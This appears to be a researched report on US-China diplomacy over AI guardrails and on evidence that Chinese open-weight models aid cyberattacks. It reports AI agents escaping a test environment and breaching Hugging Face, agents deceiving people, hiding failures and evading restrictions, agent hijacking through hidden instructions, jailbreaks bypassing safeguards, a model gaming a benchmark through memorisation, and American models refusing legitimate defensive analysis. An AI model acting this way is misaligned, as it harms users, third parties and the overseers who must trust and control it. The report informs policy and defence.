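# US requests for safety guardrails and transparency from Chinese AI developers, and China's response

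## What are Chinese AI developers asked to do, and who is asking?

Chinese companies make many of the world's most widely used AI models, and they let anyone download the best known of them. US officials, members of Congress and some state governments want these companies to build protections against misuse into their models, publish how they test them, and give warning when something goes badly wrong. They say they fear that capable, freely available models will help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Chinese officials reject the accusations of theft and the limits on chip sales that accompany the requests, but they have agreed to hold talks with the United States and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments have jointly put only a few sentences in writing, which don't require Chinese developers to change their models.

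### The models and the companies that make them

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a developer produces by training on text, code and other data. The developer of a hosted model keeps that file private. Customers send requests through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, after which anyone can download, run and modify the model without asking the developer. The usual label, "open source", is imprecise because the developers mostly keep back their training data and code, as Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Some companies do both. DeepSeek, for example, runs a chat service on its own computers and also publishes weights.

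A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop a model from helping someone cause harm. Some guardrails are built into the model, such as training it to refuse requests for a nerve agent recipe. Others operate outside it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, customer identity checks, and staff who look for abuse. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets only the built-in guardrails and can try to remove them.

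Guardrails also block some legitimate requests. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own) built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to study the malicious code with commercial American models, but Hall reports that those models refused some of the work because of their safety restrictions. The staff finished it with a Chinese open-weight model.

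A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at the time. Chinese models are close enough to that level for the term to matter. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which come from a public ranking in which people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, scored 1,464, and the best American model scored 1,503. With a gap of 39 points, people prefer the stronger model's answer about 55% of the time. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence about skill at hacking or biology.

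The developers that come up most in the American debate over open-weight models are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Tencent are internet conglomerates for which AI is one business among many. DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai and MiniMax are younger companies that focus almost entirely on AI. A conglomerate with customers, shares and cloud services abroad has more to lose from an American sanction than a younger company that gives its main product away.

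The best current figures on use come from OpenRouter, an American marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies. Seven of its ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The column in Huxiu reports that Chinese models there handle 61.2 trillion tokens a week (a token is a word or part of one), about three times the American total, and that American models had 76% of the traffic a year earlier. Both figures need to be read with caution because OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, often on price, and its count excludes everyone who goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. It also excludes copies of Chinese models that people run on their own machines. Those copies worry US officials most, and nobody seems to have a good count of them.

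### Three requests, with different addressees

American officials are asking for at least three things, and whom they ask depends on the request. They tend to speak of "guardrails" and "transparency" as one demand.

Safeguards determine what a model will and will not do, so ultimately only the company that trains the model can provide them. In the official talks, the closest thing to a concrete proposal is the reported American idea that AI labs in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. US officials would propose this to the Chinese government, which would then have to persuade its companies to take part. The idea also suits hosted models much better than open-weight ones, because a lab cannot monitor copies that other people run themselves.

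Disclosure covers a developer's safety tests, their results, and its plans for handling dangerous capabilities. Requests for disclosure are addressed to different parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of the two governments exchanging methods for testing models before release. Legislators have sent letters, and states have turned to legislation. A law California passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its definitions make no exception for foreign companies, but it is unclear whether a court could enforce it against a company in Hangzhou.

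US officials ask only the Chinese government for warnings of AI incidents. They want to be told if an AI system does serious damage across a border, or looks likely to, and they offer the same in return. China has agreed in writing only to this one of the three requests, which also requires the least of Chinese developers.

US officials also make a fourth complaint, which is easy to confuse with the others. They say Chinese companies have built their models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case American models behind paywalls and terms of use. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of making its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Distillation may affect safety, but the complaint is about theft, and a Chinese company could stop distilling without adding any guardrails.

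### Who speaks for each side

The Treasury leads on the American side because Bessent already ran the trade negotiations with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the AI talks grew out of that relationship. President Trump and Kratsios also speak for the White House, and their tone sometimes differs from Bessent's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including Chinese ones, and supplies much of the government's technical evidence. Chinese critics have almost certainly noticed that the same department administers the export controls on advanced chips. On 8 September 2026, three security agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. Congress and the states act independently, sometimes against the administration's wishes.

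He Lifeng heads the Chinese delegation. The commerce ministry reports on the talks because they take place under what both sides call the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The foreign ministry answers accusations in public. The rules for Chinese models come largely from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, rather than from either ministry. TC260 issues the AI Safety Governance Framework. In the week before the September talks became known, the internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to Reuters' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*.

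Most of the negotiators are trade and finance officials. AI developers, and the people who test models or write standards for them, have had little visible part. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the absence of private companies among the reasons to doubt that an alert system would work. Unofficial go-betweens partly make up for these absences. The most important seems to be Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and has sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

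### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI came out of a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023. Envoys met privately in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and each government published its own summary the next day. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, compared the two summaries. The American envoys raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", without publicly specifying the misuse. The Chinese envoys protested against American "restrictions and pressure", which at that time meant mainly export controls on chips and an order limiting American investment in Chinese AI. Both sides agreed that AI carried risks, but neither announced any further agreement.

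Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, told reporters that Chinese officials used those meetings mainly to learn about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical knowledge, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. This is one American's view of closed meetings, so it deserves limited weight. Her suggested test, whether the Chinese side sends technical experts, is still useful. Based on public information about the 2026 talks, neither side has clearly sent such experts.

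The Biden period produced one firm commitment, outside the Geneva talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's officials went to the Beijing summit to "open up a conversation" and see whether the two countries should have a channel of communication on AI, one of them said beforehand. A month earlier, the White House had accused China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

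Accounts differ slightly on how far the US and Chinese presidents committed to AI talks. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua University's research centre CISS, says they agreed to launch a dialogue between governments. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also says they agreed to new talks on AI safety. The Straits Times reports that they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. The two governments announced talks in July, still without an agenda.

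### The "police themselves" proposal

The attack on Hugging Face took place that same month, and by early September the public also knew that a second group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring. TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* directly links these events to the diplomacy, noting that stories about runaway agents had reached a presidential summit, which nobody had planned.

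On 4 September Reuters reported that the United States and China were preparing an AI safety dialogue for the middle of the month. The US wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI, and to raise its complaint about distillation and its worry that a future Chinese model could be as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. It also wanted to propose that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks.

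That phrase has been repeated for a long time, but it comes from one anonymous source, whom the reporters describe as briefed on the discussions. A White House official denied that any meeting was planned for mid-September (talks did follow on the 20th), and the sources warned that the agenda could change. The proposal does not appear in the published outcomes of any later meeting. It is probably best to treat it as an idea that someone in the administration floated.

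The US approach is at least consistent with how the administration treats its own companies. In June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before release, and by September the government had not published the criteria for them. Around the start of September, American officials urged the G20 countries to avoid writing rules specifically for AI, and China signed the resulting statement, the Carolina Principles. A US request for binding rules on Chinese labs would have been hard to reconcile with that position. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that Chinese officials were themselves concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

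Mundie was promoting a more specific plan, in a personal capacity, to monitor the activity of AI agents in real time under a joint framework. Chinese officials wanted to use the coming summit to reopen the question of chip exports, but they said very little in public. When asked on 7 September about the reported talks, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (Shao and Feng, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua.

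### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and He met in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents involving national security. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* quotes him as wanting "more transparency between the number one and the number two AI powers". Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, added that export controls had not been on the agenda for the AI discussion. If so, the American side had kept China's main grievance out of that discussion.

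Bessent was more specific on television afterwards. He said he hoped for a common understanding on the risks from runaway agents and "non-state actors", according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Open-weight models are relevant to the second risk because a criminal group that cannot train a strong model can download one. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and said labs were free to slow down whenever they liked.

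The next day, Xinhua reported that the two teams had held dialogues on AI and called the exchanges candid and constructive, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesman said on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI within the trade consultations. He mentioned neither guardrails nor notification. The ministry thus counted the New York meeting as the first round of the dialogue, while Bessent had described it as the meeting that set the dialogue up. Later references to a "second round" follow the Chinese count.

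Xi's state visit to Washington that week produced the only joint results in writing. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to take place by November 2026, and agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of eight outcomes, published on 26 September, also includes the dialogue and the channel. The two governments left open how the channel would work and who would decide that an incident was serious enough to report.

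According to the White House, Trump and Xi also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The administration now uses the new term for all AI, regardless of capability, but Chinese officials and newspapers still use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

The written results include no safeguards or safety tests, and Trump's remarks suggest he did not much want them there. On the morning of the summit he posted that he would discuss AI with Xi but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). A few hours later Xi stood next to him and said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, interprets this as a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy.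 That seems right, and Chinese officials could fairly ask whether they are supposed to respond to the public posture or the private diplomacy.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent set out American hopes for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This is the clearest official statement of the disclosure request in the sequence, but it concerns methods and would not require DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish test results.

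Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls again, extending them to data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The two presidents discussed AI, but accounts of what they agreed differ.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the United States and China had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was in no written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote in its own account that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control,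 but, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, it did not mention limits on military systems. The ministry's account does not contradict Bessent's, but it is much vaguer. Nobody has explained whether taking part would mean approving a whole operation or each strike.

Trump's announcement was even less specific. At a White House press conference on the same day, he said that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails". He told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports both remarks and notes that the White House did not answer a request for details of what the leaders had agreed. In Shenzhen, Trump had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. "Joint guardrails" may refer to the understanding on military decisions, to the incident channel,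 or to something the two leaders discussed informally. Until either government publishes a text, the phrase cannot count as a commitment by China or the United States.

In the CNBC interview, Bessent also called Chinese models dangerous and claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from them. That claim is wrong as stated, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI models, and Bessent himself had held OpenAI's managers responsible for that attack in September. Anthropic has also reported that a Chinese espionage campaign ran partly on Claude, which Anthropic hosts itself. Attackers could still be using Chinese models heavily, but that would need separate evidence.

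### Did the second round take place?

The next round of the AI dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, although some earlier reports had treated them as one event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published in Taiwan on 21 November, reported that both governments had confirmed the round for 27 November, again within the trade mechanism, and that their teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. Three days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave the date only as November. The article, by Gilad Abiri, argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, which would have brought the dialogue close to the first two American requests for the first time.

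As of 4 December, there appears to be no news report that the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result or a postponement. The officials may have met without announcing it, though that would be a change from New York, where Bessent spoke to reporters the same day. They may also have delayed the meeting, since the new chip controls and an American investigation into smuggled Nvidia chips had strained relations around that time. A week without news is not enough to tell which happened. Trump and Xi have another chance to meet in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

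Meanwhile the public argument has gone back to trade. On 4 December the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused countries that abuse export controls of building a "technological iron curtain". Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) also reports that the Chinese government has proposed export controls of its own on Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, which suggests that Washington is not alone in worrying about what Chinese models can do.

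## What is the evidence that Chinese models help with cyberattacks?

Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 20 November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports no example from him. The fear is justified only if Chinese models are good enough at hacking to make a difference, they comply with requests to hack, and attackers use them. There is now good evidence that the best Chinese models are capable and refuse very little. There is less evidence that attackers use them. It comes mainly from one series of attacks on financial companies in South Korea, in which the attacker also used an American model.

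### Why officials fear a Chinese equivalent of Mythos

Nearly all large programs contain flaws that could let an intruder in, but an attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. Writing a sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* by IAPS, an American policy institute. The scarcity of people who can do this has probably protected a lot of badly maintained software.

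In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) called this a step change over earlier models and a main reason for not releasing Mythos generally. Anthropic reported that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit the next morning. This matters more to officials than the best that experts can do with the model, because it suggests that many more people could carry out serious attacks.

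Anthropic gave selected defenders early access under a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This head start lasts only until someone publishes a comparable model. SC Media UK reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within six to twelve months, and that the founder of the Chinese security company 360 was already advertising "China's version of Mythos".

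When American officials planned in early September to raise the prospect of a Chinese Mythos, a comparable Chinese model probably already existed. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

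### How good the models are at hacking

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, published its first large comparison in September 2025. It ran three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's models lagged most in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. If anything, this was reassuring about DeepSeek's hacking capability, because a model that fails at hacking tasks is of limited use to a hacker even if it complies with requests.

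CAISI's 2026 evaluations are less reassuring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, then Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The main hacking results, with the 2025 figure that TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* gives for comparison, are these:

| Chinese model | Published | What the testers measured | Result | American comparison |
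|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench puzzles solved | 40% | GPT-5: 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive puzzles solved | 32% | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive puzzles solved | 39% | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench milestones reached | 21% | Mythos Preview: 57% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
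| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Average progress through a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 | Most capable models: step 28.5 |

Cybench and CTF-Archive consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a small prepared system. CTF-Archive is harder for these models, so DeepSeek's lower score in 2026 doesn't mean its models got worse. ExploitBench, which is closer to real work, uses 41 recent flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives the model both the flawed version and the fix. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the score is the share of 16 milestones, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice, that a model reaches across all the flaws.

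ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can earn points without gaining full control of the target. Kimi K3 never gained full control but scored 32%, well above GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between two CAISI publications about two weeks apart, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

The simulated network has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left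 a route through it, so a well-run bank would be a much harder target.

### GLM-5.3

The evidence changed with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced about two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai wrote that the new model's skill at hacking "developed faster than we expected" and that its scores on tests of exploitation had more than doubled. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from post-training, the further training that developers do after a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

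CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, three days before the New York talks, that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without help. It built one in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome flaws, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That is 12% against 14%, too close to show that either model is better. (Anthropic counted only complete exploits here, so its percentages can't be set beside CAISI's milestone scores.)

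On a separate internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.3 was the only one of the three Chinese models to come close to Mythos Preview, so these results don't show that Chinese models in general have reached that level.

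The cost figures are perhaps more worrying than the success rates. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Many organisations are slow to install fixes, so an attacker who can cheaply exploit known flaws doesn't need to discover new ones.

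Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued publicly for restricting models like this one, so its claims need outside confirmation. Tests by Irregular, an AI security research firm, provide some. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. Its predecessor had completed none, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular's results support the claim of a large improvement but also show GLM-5.3 well behind the newest American models on long attacks.

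In another exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs, the memorised code only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Chrome's JavaScript engine is also open source, so some of the success on ExploitBench may come from memory too, which would help less against software the model has never seen. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

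### How large is the gap?

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to convert models' scores into an estimate of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. The method estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, based on which models solved which tasks. A model with ability θ has an estimated chance of 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI then rescales ability so that a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The lag estimate depends on when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability level.

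CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, or about 14 times the odds in GPT-5.5's favour. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. That estimate covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning as well as hacking, so it doesn't measure the lag in hacking ability alone. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be about two months.

The estimated lag is shorter for hacking alone. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. UK AISI put the same model four to seven months behind the best closed models, with the seven-month figure coming from its longer simulated attacks. It had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The latest estimate, from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is a gap of about four months for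 GLM-5.3.

That figure is consistent with Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 roughly equals Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. American developers kept improving their models in between, so a Chinese model could match Mythos and still be four months behind the leaders. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. On these numbers they were right, but the estimate is from September and there doesn't seem to be a newer one.

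The gap gives defenders with early access to a strong model four months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similar one, which is not long for a hospital or a water company.

### What the models refuse to do

In the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures show how often the models complied, but they can't show whether the answers would have given an attacker much uplift, meaning help beyond what other available tools provide. The same evaluation also found DeepSeek's models comparatively weak at hacking.

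NIST also reported that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. This result concerns a different danger from the previous one, though people often mention them together. CAISI explains that in agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a website, and the agent then acts against its user. In CAISI's simulations, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away passwords. This is a good reason for a company to be careful about running its business on DeepSeek, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models help hackers break into anything.

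Neither result is a good guide to every Chinese model in 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but when CAISI searched automatically for new ones, it found attacks that worked sooner than it did for American closed models.

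But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without an openly malicious description, and it kept working for as many as 300 turns. This seems much more important than the refusals, since an attacker doesn't need to announce bad intentions. It is also a hard problem for any developer, because security staff build exploits too, to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them.

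Later models did no better. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either the exploits or the network attack, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the technique, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had spent its two-week delay on safety testing, but these weaknesses remained.

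CAISI tested the Chinese models and the closed American models differently. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it reached the American ones through their developers' services, where separate filters also check requests and answers. The comparison is fair for an attacker who would download the Chinese model, but it is weak evidence about Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services, where the companies could add their own filters. CAISI points out that the results are a lower bound on how much a downloaded model would help an attacker, because a user can remove the trained refusals.

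For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most they could do. An ordinary criminal can't get that version of GPT-5.5, and couldn't get Mythos Preview at all. So the four-month gap between the best American and Chinese models may overstate how much more help a criminal can get from American developers than from Chinese ones. For some kinds of attack, a Chinese open-weight model may already be the strongest tool that won't refuse to help. Nobody appears to have directly compared the help criminals can get from each country's models, though that comparison bears most on whether Chinese guardrails matter.

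### The attacks on South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker or group broke into seven South Korean financial companies within days. The breaches affected more than 68,000 people, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. Shinhan Bank reported that the intruders had exposed the names, telephone numbers, incomes and loan limits of about 25,000 customers.

In an analysis published on 7 October, the American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a freely available Chinese program that automates the testing of a network's defences, and run it mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, both through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This is the best public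 evidence for Bessent's remark because it names the models and comes from files on servers connected with the attacks.

It is less clear how much the models contributed. South Korean authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks when Mint reported on them. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, thought that people alone could hardly have attacked so many companies so quickly. He thought similar attacks would normally take weeks or months to plan and carry out. If he is right, the models mainly added speed and scale. The intruders got in through supporting systems, such as a loan enquiry service for brokers, which were less secure than the banks' core systems.

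The attacker used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded on none of the tasks in Anthropic's internal benchmark, and so apparently didn't need anything like Mythos. People who worry about a Chinese Mythos fear sophisticated exploits against well-protected software, but the documented damage came from a cheaper, weaker model inside a program that supplied its next instructions. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this surrounding software, which can turn a chatbot into an agent. Safeguards that apply only to the most capable models would probably not have covered this attack.

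ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), so the attacker had a choice. DeepSeek may have been attractive because it refused less, or simply because it was cheap. The company could in principle have closed the account if the attacker used its hosted service, but it could have done nothing if the attacker used a downloaded copy.

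Nobody has established who was responsible. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker, and thought the motive was money. One file contained a possible profile of a security researcher from Guangdong, but the person's date of birth and stated age didn't match, as The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports. Logpresso, a security company in Seoul, later found links between an account in the case and a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients, but said the links did not prove who carried out the attacks, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. Lim also warned against blaming China just because the tool was Chinese, since anyone in the world could download it. After the attacks, the developer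 of ARTEX stopped distributing it publicly.

The House committees call South Korea "an early warning", which seems about right for a single case. They also held classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the government may know of more attacks than the public does. The other public evidence mostly shows that hackers are interested in Chinese models, not that they have used them in attacks. In June 2026 a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This is somewhat at odds with CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks didn't work well on the model, though the hackers may have had better ones.

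### Attacks and accidents involving American models

American models have a longer public record of use in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* describes the campaign as the first reported cyberattack orchestrated by AI. Guardrails on Chinese models would have made no difference to this campaign, because the group chose an American hosted model and got past its safeguards.

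The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an accident that began when an experimental OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test. No criminal had asked for this, so training a model to refuse malicious requests would not obviously have prevented it. Anthropic disclosed four smaller incidents in which Claude had internet access during hacking evaluations, and notified the affected parties. It missed one of the four in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

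In September Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operator's control, so the known serious cases of runaway agents are American.

Known cases probably undercount the misuse of downloaded models, by an unknown amount, so a count of cases doesn't show that American models are more dangerous. Anthropic found the 2025 campaign because it could see what its customers were doing with Claude. Nobody has a similar view of downloaded copies, and CrowdStrike learned which models the South Korean attacker used only because a server held records of them. Joshua Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He expects a criminal market to develop around hosting such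 models for attackers. That would weaken one point in the sceptics' favour, that the full GLM-5.3 needs far more computing power than most criminals own.

Saxe also complains that American companies have kept their best models from many of the people who defend networks. Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem in July and had to use a Chinese model. Some American providers offer special access to researchers who study defence, but Foerster says academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

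## What is the evidence that they could help someone make a biological weapon?

Nobody is publicly known to have used AI, Chinese or American, in a biological attack, so the evidence comes from tests. The best Chinese models answer hard written questions about laboratory biology better than specialists do, and most of them refuse dangerous questions far less often than the best-protected American models. Nobody has shown that these models' answers would enable an untrained person to do the laboratory work, and the few studies of that question are too small or too old to settle it.

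### The concern

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that few people want to kill on a large scale, and that those who do rarely have the biological training for it. The worry is that a model could supply part of that training by explaining methods, helping to choose between them, and working out why an experiment failed. People normally learn these skills from colleagues over several years.

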